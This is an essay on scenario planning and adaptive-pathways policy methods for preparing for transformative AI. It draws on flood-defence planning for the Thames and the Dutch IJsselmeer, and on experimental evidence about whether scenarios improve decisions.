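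Four futures built from two uncertainties are easy to compare but leave out a great deal. The number of possible futures grows very quickly as planners add uncertainties. Ten variables with five possible values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625 combinations, and reviewing them at one minute each, without stopping, would take more than eighteen years. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) used fourteen variables with three or four values each, giving 15,116,544 combinations.

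Many combinations are contradictory, and planners can find these without reading every combination. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each has 25 possible pairs of values, so planners need only make 1,125 judgements. If they decide that two values cannot occur together, such as stalled AI progress and the replacement of nearly all office workers by 2030, they eliminate 390,625 combinations at once. Kilian and colleagues use a version of this check, which specialists call cross-consistency assessment. They also surveyed experts on the likelihood and impact of each value and used the answers to identify four clusters. Convergence Analysis points out that this makes the scenarios only as good as the experts' forecasts, a weakness for a method many people adopt because they distrust those forecasts.

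The British office used a simpler procedure for its 2023 set. It gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations, and 13 of these passed a consistency check. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 variables and dropped those that were mostly causes or consequences of the others. The remaining nine were yes-or-no variables, which gave 512 combinations. Its staff removed the ones they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and settled on five after months of expert feedback.

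Readers may dispute the judgement behind each cut. The Centre removed futures in which the United States and China race for AI dominance before AI can speed up AI research, reasoning that only such a speed-up would make AI a national security priority. But governments might well race because they expect the speed-up. The Centre also left out futures with powerful open-weight systems and no large-scale misuse. It says it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the happier outcome is unlikely. An agency deciding whether to restrict open systems would need to put those futures back, or every scenario with powerful open systems would include large-scale misuse and so favour restriction.

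A planner can avoid the explosion of combinations by taking each variable separately. Convergence Analysis cites Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law with variables that made 486 combinations and mostly assessed the law against one variable at a time. This is manageable, but it misses the interactions between variables that made the agency's table informative. At Shell, Wack instead learned more about the world until he could rule out some of the apparent possibilities. This took more work than a consistency check, but managers could examine and dispute his team's reasons for leaving out a future.

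### When readers take a story for a prediction

Critics worry that readers will take a vivid scenario as a forecast, however carefully planners label it. Some news outlets did report *AI 2027* as a prediction, though they had some excuse. The title is a year, and the group itself now writes that in *AI 2027* it "predicted" either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Specialists at the Centre for Future Generations used the project's estimates of future computing power as an upper bound for their own scenarios, which was reasonable because the estimates came from an analysis of chip production and supply. But ordinary readers will find it hard to separate estimates from invented events in a story that mixes them.

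Detail makes the problem worse because it usually makes a story more convincing while making it less likely. A ten-step story in which each step has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true.

Planners usually publish several scenarios without ranking them, though whether to assign probabilities is disputed. The number of scenarios also matters. Wilkinson and Kupers report that when Shell offered three, managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 the company normally offered two. The British set may have the same weakness, because its five scenarios fall into slower, continued and faster progress, and an official could easily settle on the middle group.

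Clear labels help a little. The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040* as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but says that the effects it describes once the plan is in place are predictions. A reader therefore has to remember that the project does not expect the United States and China to reach the agreement, but does expect the consequences it describes if they do.

Planners can counter a vivid scenario by giving the reader a rival one in equal detail. They cannot simply make scenarios less vivid, because sober ones can fail to move readers, as Shell's 1971 set failed to move its managers. *AI 2027* has two endings, but both follow the same timeline until late 2027, so the second ending did nothing to make the date seem less certain. The European set varies the speed of progress as well as the outcome, so someone who reads both The Plateau and Take-Off sees two incompatible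 accounts of the same years.

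## The case for adaptive pathways

An official who has read both The Plateau and Take-Off still has to decide what to do this year. Only some of the futures in the agency's table call for emergency powers, and the table gave no date for starting work on them. Under adaptive pathways, planners commit to the first steps and tie the later ones to triggers. People who expect transformative AI in three years can then back the same plan as people who expect it in thirty, because they disagree only about when the later steps will be needed.

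Flood planners developed the method because the alternatives are expensive. Defences built for the most likely sea level fail if the water rises faster, and building for the worst case straight away wastes money if the water rises slowly. The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012), the long-term flood plan for London, calls such unneeded defences a "white elephant". Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that the search for better predictions can do harm in problems like climate change, and that people should deal with uncertainty through the actions they choose.

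### From a goal to a map of routes

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combined two earlier methods. In the first, adaptive policymaking, which Walker, Rahman and Cave proposed in 2001, the planner draws up a basic plan, works out how it could fail, and prepares responses to use if monitoring shows a need for them. This method gave planners little help in deciding the order of actions. The second, adaptation pathways, ordered actions by how long each would keep working, but did not explain how to turn that order into a plan.

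Haasnoot and colleagues tried the combination on the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. They simplified the problem heavily and presented the result as an illustration.

The planners start with a goal specific enough that they can tell when they are missing it. For the lake, the goal is no floods and enough fresh water for the next hundred years, with a shortage at most about once in ten years. They then check whether current policy would meet the goal in several possible futures. In the Dutch scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 cm by 2100, and a population of 16 million either falls to 12 million or grows to 24 million. Wherever current policy would miss the goal, the planners look for actions that could close the gap.

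Next they estimate each action's tipping point, the condition under which it no longer meets the goal, and when that condition would be reached. The dates need only be roughly right. Raising the lake by 10 cm, which the existing dikes and sluices can handle, would work until the 2050s. More efficient water use in the surrounding region would last until between 2050 and 2070. Raising the lake by 1.1 m would last beyond 2100, but it would require rebuilding much of the infrastructure and damage shallow-water habitats.

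The tipping point depends on the goal as well as on the climate. Haasnoot and colleagues first estimated that existing policy would be adequate for about 30 years. Newer modelling showed that they had in effect assumed a goal of limiting shortages to once in a hundred years. Under the actual goal of once in ten years, the policy might last about 50 years.

The planners then draw the routes as a map like a metro plan. Each action is a line that runs forward in time and ends in a terminal at the action's tipping point, with stations along the way where planners can change to another line. They leave out illogical routes, such as starting with a huge project when a small one would do for decades without ruling out the huge one later. Every remaining route meets the goal, though some cost more or do more damage on the way. The Dutch map has two time scales beneath it, one for moderate climate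 change and one for strong change, so the same map serves both scenarios, with each station reached sooner under strong change.

Planners with different values will prefer different routes. In the Dutch example, someone who trusts government to control nature would manage the lake's level, an environmentalist would reduce demand for water, and a believer in markets would count on new technology and drought-tolerant crops. But all three could accept more efficient water use as a first step and argue about the rest when their routes diverge. Deep uncertainty includes disagreement about how to value outcomes, and a shared first step lets planners start despite that disagreement.

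Finally, the planners choose signposts and set a trigger for each. For water demand, Haasnoot and colleagues suggest tracking the area of farmland and the crops on it, which change slowly and are easy to monitor. The plan lists the actions to take now, the cheap steps that keep later actions possible, and the signposts. The planners take other actions only when a trigger is reached, and they revise the map as they learn.

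The agency preparing for AI could do the same for its testing team. Suppose the goal is to examine every leading system for dangerous abilities before release, each examination takes six weeks, and the team can run two at once. The team can then examine about 17 systems a year, and it reaches its tipping point at the eighteenth. The number of releases a year is a natural signpost, and hiring has to begin well before that number reaches 17. The agency could not have worked out any of this from the goal of making AI safe alone. Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague on purpose, which makes it hard to tell when an action has stopped working.

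### The Thames plan

About 1.42 million people live behind the tidal defences of the Thames estuary, which consist of 330 km of walls and embankments and several movable barriers. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, closes the largest of these, the Thames Barrier in east London, when a North Sea storm pushes extra water on top of a high tide. In 2002 the agency began work on a strategy to 2100. It later concluded that the sea would probably rise by 20 to 90 cm over the century, and that melting polar ice might in an extreme case bring the total to 2 m.

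The planners worked out what the present defences could withstand and attached an action to each limit, rather than designing for one of these figures. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) sets out the limits, and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the dates by which the agency now expects to need the work. The storm tide in the table has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and engineers measure its height from a fixed national reference level.

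| Limit | Work to finish before then | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Storm tide at Southend, near the sea, exceeds 5.24 m | Raise walls downstream of the Barrier by 30 to 60 cm | 2040 |
| Barrier closes more than 50 times a year on average | Raise walls upstream by about 50 cm, in each of two stages | 2050 and 2090 |
| Storm tide at the Barrier exceeds 6.5 m | Upgrade or replace the Barrier, and raise downstream walls by another 1 to 1.5 m | 2070 |

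The second limit exists because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates. With higher walls upstream, the agency can let higher tides through and close the Barrier less often.

If the sea rises faster than expected, the deadlines come earlier but the planned heights stay the same. People who disagree about how fast it will rise can therefore agree on the height of the next wall, even if they expect to need it in different decades. In the first full review, the Environment Agency used newer projections to move the first upstream deadline from 2065 to 2050, and did not change the designs.

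The hardest choice is what to do about the Barrier. The 2012 plan kept four types of option open: improve the existing structure, add storage areas that take in some of the flood water, build a new barrier further downstream, or build one with locks so that ships can pass while it is closed. The two leading options, an improved Barrier and a new one at Long Reach, required the same work until 2070. The Environment Agency estimated that the first 40 years would cost £3.3 billion and the rest of the century £6 to 7 billion. The agency put off this choice, on which about two-thirds of the spending depended.

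Revising the worst case did not change the work planned for the first decades. The planners had started with a rise in extreme water levels of up to 4.2 m, and later research reduced this to 2.7 m. As a result, they dropped one option, a permanent dam that would shut out the tide. The Environment Agency also expects to need a barrier with locks by 2120 whichever option it picks now.

### Setting the trigger

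The limits in the table are tipping points, and the work has to be complete before the water gets there. To find the trigger, the planner subtracts the rise that will take place during construction:

trigger level = limit − (rate of rise × lead time)

Suppose a defence can cope with 30 cm of sea-level rise and its replacement takes 15 years to plan and build.

| Rate of rise | Defence reaches its limit | Decision due | Sea-level rise at that point |
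|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm a year | Year 50 | Year 35 | 21 cm |
| 12 mm a year | Year 25 | Year 10 | 12 cm |

A trigger fixed at 21 cm would work at the slower rate. At the faster rate, the sea reaches 21 cm halfway through year 17, and the replacement is ready halfway through year 32. The old defence passed its limit in year 25, so by the time the replacement is ready, the town has been inadequately protected for seven and a half years and the sea is 9 cm above that limit. The trigger therefore has to depend on how fast the signpost is changing as well as on its level.

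The rate can also change after the decision. If the sea rises at 6 mm a year until year 35 and then at 12, a planner who started building in year 35, on time for the old rate, finishes seven and a half years late. The planner can allow for this by setting the trigger for the fastest rate that seems plausible during construction. That puts the trigger at 12 cm, and if the sea keeps rising at 6 mm a year, the replacement is finished in year 35, fifteen years before anyone needs it.

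This matters on the Thames, where the rate of sea level rise has been changing. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the monitoring data, the sea at Southend rose by about 1.4 mm a year relative to the land between 1911 and 2018, but 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. A planner who relied on the century-long average would underestimate the recent rate by more than half. The highest official British projection, which the review adopted for planning, is a rise of 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100. About 10 cm of that had happened by 2018, so the rest would require an average of nearly 13 mm a year, three and a half times the recent rate.

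The lead time is uncertain too. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that planning the downstream walls will take 10 to 15 years, up from five in the original plan. In the example above, if the replacement took 25 years instead of 15 and the sea rose at 12 mm a year, the decision would have to be made on the first day.

So a planner who adopts pathways still needs a forecast, but over a shorter period. In 2012 the Environment Agency did not have to know the sea level in 2100 to start work on the walls. In 2040, when it is due to choose the future of the Barrier, it will have to judge how high storm tides will be around 2070, when the chosen system should be operating, and for some time afterwards. The claim that nobody has to agree on a forecast is true of the first steps. For each later step, planners need to agree on what will happen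 over the next lead time, and trend extrapolation is an obvious way to help them.

### Lock-in and the price of open options

Waiting is only useful if the options are still available afterwards. Planners call it lock-in when an early choice removes later ones or makes them much more expensive. As the sea rises, the Dutch could keep the land around the IJsselmeer safe in two ways. They could let the lake rise too, so that surplus water still drains out by gravity, or hold it at its present level and pump the water out. If they build the pumps and keep the lake low, they can no longer raise it to store extra water for dry summers. Developers can also cause lock-in. If they cover the shore outside the dikes with ordinary houses, raising the lake would flood the houses, so Haasnoot and colleagues suggest allowing only adaptable buildings there, even though nobody may need the higher level before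 2080.

Keeping options open takes money and land. A new Thames barrier would need land on both banks, and the Environment Agency has marked out areas of interest of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend, which it hopes to narrow down. Until it chooses, it needs rights to land for every option, including the flood storage areas, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. The Agency can also keep options open by building walls on foundations strong enough to support a higher wall later. These foundations cost more at first but may save a good deal over the structure's life, provided the wall is eventually raised.

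A planner can work out when such a payment is worthwhile. Suppose that reserving a site costs £2 million a year for 15 years, £30 million in total, and that losing it would add £500 million to the cost of a barrier. Leaving interest aside, the reservation is worthwhile if the chance of needing the site is above 30/500, or 6 per cent. Two advisers who put the chance at 20 and 60 per cent can both support it. If one of them put it at 2 per cent instead, the decision would depend on whose estimate was better. Pathways therefore reduce, but don't eliminate, the decisions that depend on disputed probabilities.

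In AI policy, an emergency bill is easy to keep ready, because a few officials can revise it every year or two. The powers in the bill are harder to preserve, since they become less effective each time a company publishes the weights of a powerful system. An agency that wants to keep those powers in reserve therefore has to consider open releases now, years before it would use them. Blocking a release to preserve the powers means a large loss, because it prevents everything that researchers and firms would have done with the open system.

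### What the method needs

Sea level suits adaptive pathways unusually well. Tide gauges have recorded it for over a century, and it moves by millimetres a year. Flood defences also have physical limits, and engineers can measure how much water a wall will hold back. Scientists know what drives sea level: warming water expands, glaciers and ice sheets melt, and the land in south-east England is slowly sinking. They disagree about how quickly the polar ice will go, but under every climate scenario the sea keeps rising for centuries. Some understanding of the mechanism lets planners put a rough ceiling on how far the signpost could move during one lead time. Good measurements alone would not be enough, because they could not rule out a sudden jump.

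Even on the Thames, some signals are much easier to interpret than others. One of the plan's limits is an average of 50 Barrier closures a year. Between the Barrier's opening in 1982 and 2020, only three years had more than ten closures, but one of them, the year from mid-2013, had 50. A trigger tied to a single year's count would have gone off that year, yet the Environment Agency finds no statistically significant increase in closures so far. To estimate when the average will reach 50, the agency uses projections of the highest regular tides, which change more smoothly than closure counts. River flows are even harder to interpret. Over the past 30 years, 93 per cent of the flows the agency analysed increased, but it cannot yet tell whether this is a lasting change or chance.

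The first of three conditions for a pathway to work is a readable signal. Planners usually get one by monitoring something that changes slowly and steadily and is one step removed from the harm, so they have to be confident about how the two are linked. The link between regular tides and Barrier closures depends mostly on arithmetic and weather. The link between AI time horizons and dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or evading human control, is much less certain.

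The second condition is that the warning time must be longer than the lead time. The Thames planners met it partly through luck. They found that the existing defences had more spare capacity than anyone had thought, so the Barrier should last until 2070 and the largest decision could wait. A city with failing defences would have to commit to a large project at the start.

Planners can also shorten lead times by doing the slow parts of an action in advance. Early work on land rights, outline designs and environmental studies reduces the wait between choosing a barrier and using it. The AI agency could likewise recruit the people who would run the emergency office and rehearse with the companies. If such steps cut the lead time for the emergency powers from three years to six months, a trigger at the start of an eight-month takeoff would come early enough to be useful.

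The third condition is that someone must be obliged to act on the readings when they arrive. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes the schedule for the Thames plan, under which staff check the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten. The agency published a summary of the latest monitoring review in August 2026. It has also committed to reassessing all the Barrier options by 2030 and deciding by 2040. Without such dates, people could easily put off acting on a problem that grows by a few millimetres a year.

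But the Environment Agency maintains only 12 per cent of the estuary's roughly 3,000 fixed defences, or 39 per cent by length. The rest belong to companies, councils and private landowners. In London, an 1879 law allows the agency to repair a neglected defence and bill the owner. Outside the area the law covers, the agency has no express power to make owners do the work, so when a trigger is reached there, it may have to ask for their cooperation.

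The AI agency would be in a weaker position. Its signposts would depend largely on measurements that companies make or permit, and the companies write their own thresholds and can revise them. Its emergency powers would still be a draft bill when the trigger came, so ministers would have to persuade a legislature to pass it during a crisis. A legislature could instead pass the powers early and leave them dormant until a named official certifies that the signpost has reached its trigger. That official would have to report on a fixed date each year, even if nothing had happened.

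## Do scenarios improve decisions? The experiments

Whether the agency should spend a month writing four scenarios and judging its options in each depends on whether people who plan this way make better decisions. Frith and Tapinos (2020) report in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most writing on the method explains how to do it and asserts that it works, but rarely offers robust evidence. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) point out in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that at the last count there were 23 distinct ways of building scenarios, few of which researchers have tested.

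Supporters who say scenarios work may mean that officials change their minds, that they choose more robust options, or that events turn out better. One of these does not guarantee the next, because an official can change her mind in the wrong direction and a robust choice can do worse than a gamble that happens to succeed. Most experiments measure changes of mind, a few measure choices, and hardly any measure results.

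### Changed minds

Most of the experimental subjects have been students. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) instead studied people who plan for a living. The researchers ran workshops for a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States, each of which wanted advice on what to build for the next 30 years. The participants were company owners, transport executives and government planners, invited for their knowledge.

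A few days before the workshop, each expert judged every proposed investment and rated their own confidence. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of employers in each group. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario. Its members divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that future, and vetoed up to three as wasteful. Then they answered the original questions again. In the afternoon, the groups compared results across all the scenarios and answered the questions a third time.

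Most judgements changed. At the port, 198 of 285 were different by the end of the day, in either the advice or the confidence behind it. But average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after, so gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice for their real plans. Some of the changes may therefore come from people answering the same question slightly differently on another day, and nobody can say how many.

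The direction of the changes is harder to dismiss. Of the port judgements that changed after the morning session, 47 per cent became more favourable to the investment. The share was 63 per cent for investments the group had found useful in its scenario and 31 per cent for those it had found wasteful. The questionnaire asked about the next 30 years, not about the scenario, and the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random. The experts therefore had no more reason to expect their assigned future than any of the others, but their advice still leaned towards it. Group discussion and a wish to be consistent with the votes just cast may each explain part of this. Even so, it looks much like what happened to readers of *AI 2027*, and these were specialists who knew that other scenarios existed.

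Scenarios changed 37 per cent of the judgements that port experts had been certain of beforehand, compared with 71 per cent of judgements overall. The difference is partly due to the scale, since someone who is already certain cannot become more so. People may also discount a story that contradicts a firm belief. If so, scenarios work least well on the managers Wack most wanted to reach.

### Do scenarios cure overconfidence?

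Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow. For example, someone might give a hundred ranges, each meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth, when only fifty contain it. Supporters of scenarios often recommend them as a remedy, but two early experiments gave conflicting results.

Schoemaker (1993), a management scholar and one of the method's best-known advocates, asked MBA students to estimate ranges for quantities they had chosen themselves, such as a company's profit margin or market share. The ranges widened after the students used scenarios, but he had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 students read one scenario, two or, as a control, none, and then forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident than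 those who read none, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished between how confident people say they are and how uncertain they think the quantity is, and the number and type of scenarios affected the latter. A student could therefore give a wider range for the murder rate and also feel surer that the range was right, as people often do after reading something informative about a subject. Phadnis and colleagues suggest other explanations, including the control group and the MBA students' greater familiarity with their questions.

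Neither experiment shows that anyone's forecasts became more accurate. A manager who widens a forecast of market share from 10–12 per cent to 5–30 per cent has improved it only if the old range was too narrow, and establishing that takes many forecasts and outcomes. Fifty-year forecasts from the mid-1990s cannot be checked until the 2040s.

Merely listing every possibility doesn't seem to help. Hu and Simmons (2019) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences, and asked some of them to say how likely each possible outcome was. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, this usually increased overconfidence, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed. Nobody read or wrote a story, so this was not scenario planning, but it does count against the idea that simply considering the whole range of outcomes makes people humble.

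People may benefit more from scenarios they write themselves. Newby-Clark and colleagues found in 2000 that people predicting how long a task would take concentrated on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, cite the same study as evidence that people find scenarios more plausible, and are less overconfident, when they write their own. An official may therefore learn more from drafting a scenario in which the testing team fails than from reading one.

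### How stories change the odds

Stories can also distort judgements of likelihood. One such distortion is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In a talk, Andrew Parker, a behavioural scientist at RAND, gives the example of a hot, urbanised future, which may feel more likely than a hot future, although every hot, urbanised future is also a hot one. He adds that vivid scenarios are easier to recall, and people tend to think that what comes easily to mind is likely (Maven's Notebook, *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios*).

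In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described a related effect in scenario exercises with political experts on the futures of Canada and Japan. When the experts split broad possibilities into detailed ones and judged each separately, their probabilities added up to more than one. The experts most open to competing ideas, who were otherwise the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities most.

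Suppose an official gives fast AI progress a 20 per cent chance and slower progress 80 per cent. She then reads three detailed accounts of how fast progress might happen and gives them 15, 10 and 10 per cent. Her estimate for fast progress is now 35 per cent, but she still gives slower progress 80, for a total of 115. Part of the rise from 20 to 35 may be justified, because one of the accounts may describe a route she had overlooked. But the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one of her figures is too high.

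Dividing everything by 1.15 makes the total correct and puts fast progress at 30 per cent, but it does not remove the distortion. If she had instead read three accounts of slower progress and raised its chance to 95 per cent, the same correction would have put fast progress at 17 per cent. Her answer depends on which side the scenario writers described in more detail. Only one of the five scenarios in the British government's 2026 set is a take-off, so the set could unintentionally distort its readers' estimates in the same way.

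The distortion matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. In the earlier example of reserving land for a barrier, the payment was worthwhile if the chance of needing the site was above 6 per cent. An adviser whose estimate rose from 4 to 8 per cent after a vivid workshop would go from opposing the payment to supporting it.

Schoemaker saw some of this as useful. He argued that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because the appeal of a detailed story gets people to take seriously a future they would otherwise have dismissed. This is reasonable if the aim is to get managers to consider more possibilities, but it causes a problem if they then write down odds, because the story also inflates their estimate of its probability. The agency can reduce this bias by asking for probabilities before the workshop, or from people who didn't attend, and using the scenarios only to judge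 its options.

### More robust choices

The most direct test of robustness compared scenarios with forecasts in a simulated fishery. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a management strategy that balanced income against conservation under high uncertainty about the fishery's future. They randomly assigned participants to a computer tool that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts with probabilities. Parker, one of the researchers, says there were 79 possible policy combinations. Eighteen had a relatively high expected value, and five of those were also robust.

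Both groups explored the options similarly and were equally good at finding strategies with a high expected value. But the scenario group chose the robust strategies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. Members of the forecast group more often agreed that they had pictured a single future and planned for it, even though only their display gave explicit likelihoods.

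This is better evidence than a workshop without a control group, because the two groups differed only in what the screen showed them. The Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, which set out the project's plan, predicted that scenarios would help people discover a new, adaptive strategy missing from the options they were first given. In the published experiment, scenarios helped people choose among strategies but made no clear difference to how they searched for them. So the experiment supports using scenarios to compare the agency's three options, but gives less support for expecting a workshop to produce a fourth.

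The fishery experiment also made robustness easy to choose, because the robust strategies were all among those that did well on average, so participants gave up little by picking them. In real decisions, robustness often means giving something up, as when a government pays for emergency staff it may never use. Attention to worst cases would favour such spending whether or not it was worthwhile, and the experiment could not show when people had gone too far. Whether a robust choice is the better one depends partly on how probable the different outcomes are.

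Phadnis and colleagues found a similar shift among practitioners at the federal agency. They asked 27 experts about four strategies for funding 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside before choosing projects.

| Strategy | Before the workshop | After comparing the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
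| Second | 15% | 15% |
| Third | 12% | 23% |
| Money set aside (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

Half of the recommendations were still for the least flexible strategy. The researchers suggest the experts may have thought American infrastructure was in such poor condition that work had to start whatever the future held. The shift is moderate evidence at best. The 351 recommendations came from only 27 people, and there was no control group. The questionnaire also drew attention to how flexible each strategy was, which may have suggested an answer to people who had just spent a day discussing uncertainty.

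How planners produce the scenarios could matter too. For *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015), Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues interviewed experts about scenarios that a computer had found by searching for the conditions under which a policy fails. The experts thought these scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs, while written scenarios were easier to understand and better for deciding what the problem was. Nobody has a model of AI as good as the fishery model, so the results of a computer search would reflect whatever the modellers assumed.

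AI policymakers could run a version of the fishery experiment without such a model. RAND has already run its *Infinite Potential* exercise six times with the same crisis. An organiser could instead give half the teams a forecast with probabilities and the other half a set of scenarios, then ask every team to divide the same budget. A separate panel would score each budget against futures it had written beforehand and kept secret. The scores would reflect the panel's own judgment of robustness, and the experiment would cost little more than the exercises governments already hold.

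### When scenarios made decisions worse

Goodwin and colleagues tested scenarios alongside past data, which is how most planners encounter them. They showed 68 business students 20 weeks of demand for each of six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand for each product and then divided a factory's capacity of 750 units among the products.

The researchers generated the past demand figures so that demand for every product varied randomly around 125 units, with no trend. The best forecast was therefore always 125. One group saw only these figures. A second group also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read strongly worded versions. In one optimistic scenario, a phone had good reviews and might sell more, while in the matching pessimistic scenario a dispute with a supplier might hold up production.

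| | No scenarios | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average forecast error, in units | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Expected sales from the production plan, in units | 665 | 628 | 643 |

The best possible plan would have sold 696 units on average, and ordinary forecasting software had an error of 10.7. The students with scenarios forecast worse, which led to worse production plans. When the researchers replaced every student's forecast with the software's and adjusted the plans to use full capacity, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

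People who extend a series by eye put too much weight on the latest figure, and scenarios seem to have made the students do this more. For every 10 units by which the last week's demand exceeded the average, students without scenarios raised their forecast by about 11, when they should have barely changed it. Students with scenarios raised it by about 15. Each pair of scenarios was meant to show that demand could go either way, but Goodwin and colleagues conclude that students believed the optimistic one and discounted the other after a good week, and did the reverse after a bad one.

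The scenarios made no significant difference to the students' overconfidence either. The students' stated confidence implied that demand typically varied by five or six units a week, but the true figure was 12.5 for half the products and 25 for the rest. Strong scenarios had no more effect than mild ones.

Earlier work had similar results. Schnaars and Topol reported in 1987 that optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios made forecasters more confident but not more accurate. Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013), in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, gave people past data and a model's forecasts along with a best case, a worst case, both or neither, and Goodwin and colleagues report that scenarios again raised confidence. In two experiments described in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who had seen an opposing scenario gave different forecasts for the one in front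 of them. This complicates any table that judges options separately under each future, because a judgement about one future should not depend on which others the planner has read.

These results do not show that scenarios are generally harmful. Nothing in the students' data ever changed, so a story about change could only mislead them, and they had to produce a single forecast, which is not what Wack designed scenarios for. But an official who reads a set of AI scenarios the week after a startling or disappointing new model is in a similar position. Goodwin and colleagues suggest giving the optimistic and pessimistic cases to separate groups so that neither is ignored. The transport workshops did roughly this, and the experts' average confidence did not rise.

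The students also rated the scenarios as useful for making forecasts, with averages of 4.4 and 4.3 out of 5. This weakens several favourable studies, which rely on participants' opinions of their own decisions. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found, in an experiment with 252 management students, that scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a loss instead of a gain. That result does not depend on self-assessment. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the paper's other finding, that scenario planning improved decisions more than traditional planning tools did, relied on the students' own reports of quality.

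Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023), in *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, had 11 company staff and 36 engineering students choose between product concepts, with or without scenarios, and rate how they had decided. The groups with scenarios did relatively better on six of seven measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and some arose only because the other group's ratings fell. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, studied four companies and found that participants became more intuitive decision-makers, which isn't obviously an improvement.

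### Better results

The experiment that comes closest to testing results used a business game. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had people play a strategy simulation over many rounds, in which a successful strategy stopped working and players had to change course to succeed. Players who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The effect was weaker for players who had done very well with the old strategy, much as the transport experts who were certain beforehand changed their judgements least.

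This result seems to contradict the experiment with phones and tablets, but both would fit if scenarios make people readier to believe that things are changing. That readiness would have helped in the business game, where something had changed, and hurt with the demand figures, where nothing had. Neither experiment shows that scenarios help people tell whether something has changed, which is what an agency watching an AI trend would most like to know.

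Scenarios may work as a kind of insurance. In the demand experiment they reduced expected sales by about 3 to 6 per cent. If a planner who uses scenarios loses 4 per cent in each ordinary period, and a real break comes in one period in ten, the losses over the nine ordinary periods add up to 36 per cent of one period's value. Scenarios are then worthwhile only if they save at least that much when the break comes. They probably would for a company that might otherwise be wiped out. Planners could also avoid at least part of the loss by leaving the forecasting to a statistical method and using scenarios only to compare options.

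There is little evidence from outside the laboratory on whether scenarios improve results. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about scenarios. This finding is more credible because the reviewers, Lempert and colleagues at RAND, use and promote these methods. They identified only one empirical study of whether organisations that use scenarios perform better.

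Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital than those that didn't. Phadnis and colleagues object that the cause may run the other way, because a company that is already doing well has money and staff to spare for thinking about the future. Size could also explain the link. According to the European review, most business users of scenarios are large firms in capital-intensive industries, so comparing users with non-users may partly mean comparing large companies with small ones.

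A better study would follow companies before and after they took up scenarios, or persuade a random half of a group to do so. But few companies publish how they make strategy, and the effect would be hard to detect. Suppose returns on capital have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across firms, and scenarios add one point. By a common rule of thumb, researchers would need 16 × (10/1)² = 1,600 firms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Such a study is impossible for transformative AI, which will probably arrive only once, so any evidence will have to come from substitutes such as games, exercises and other industries.

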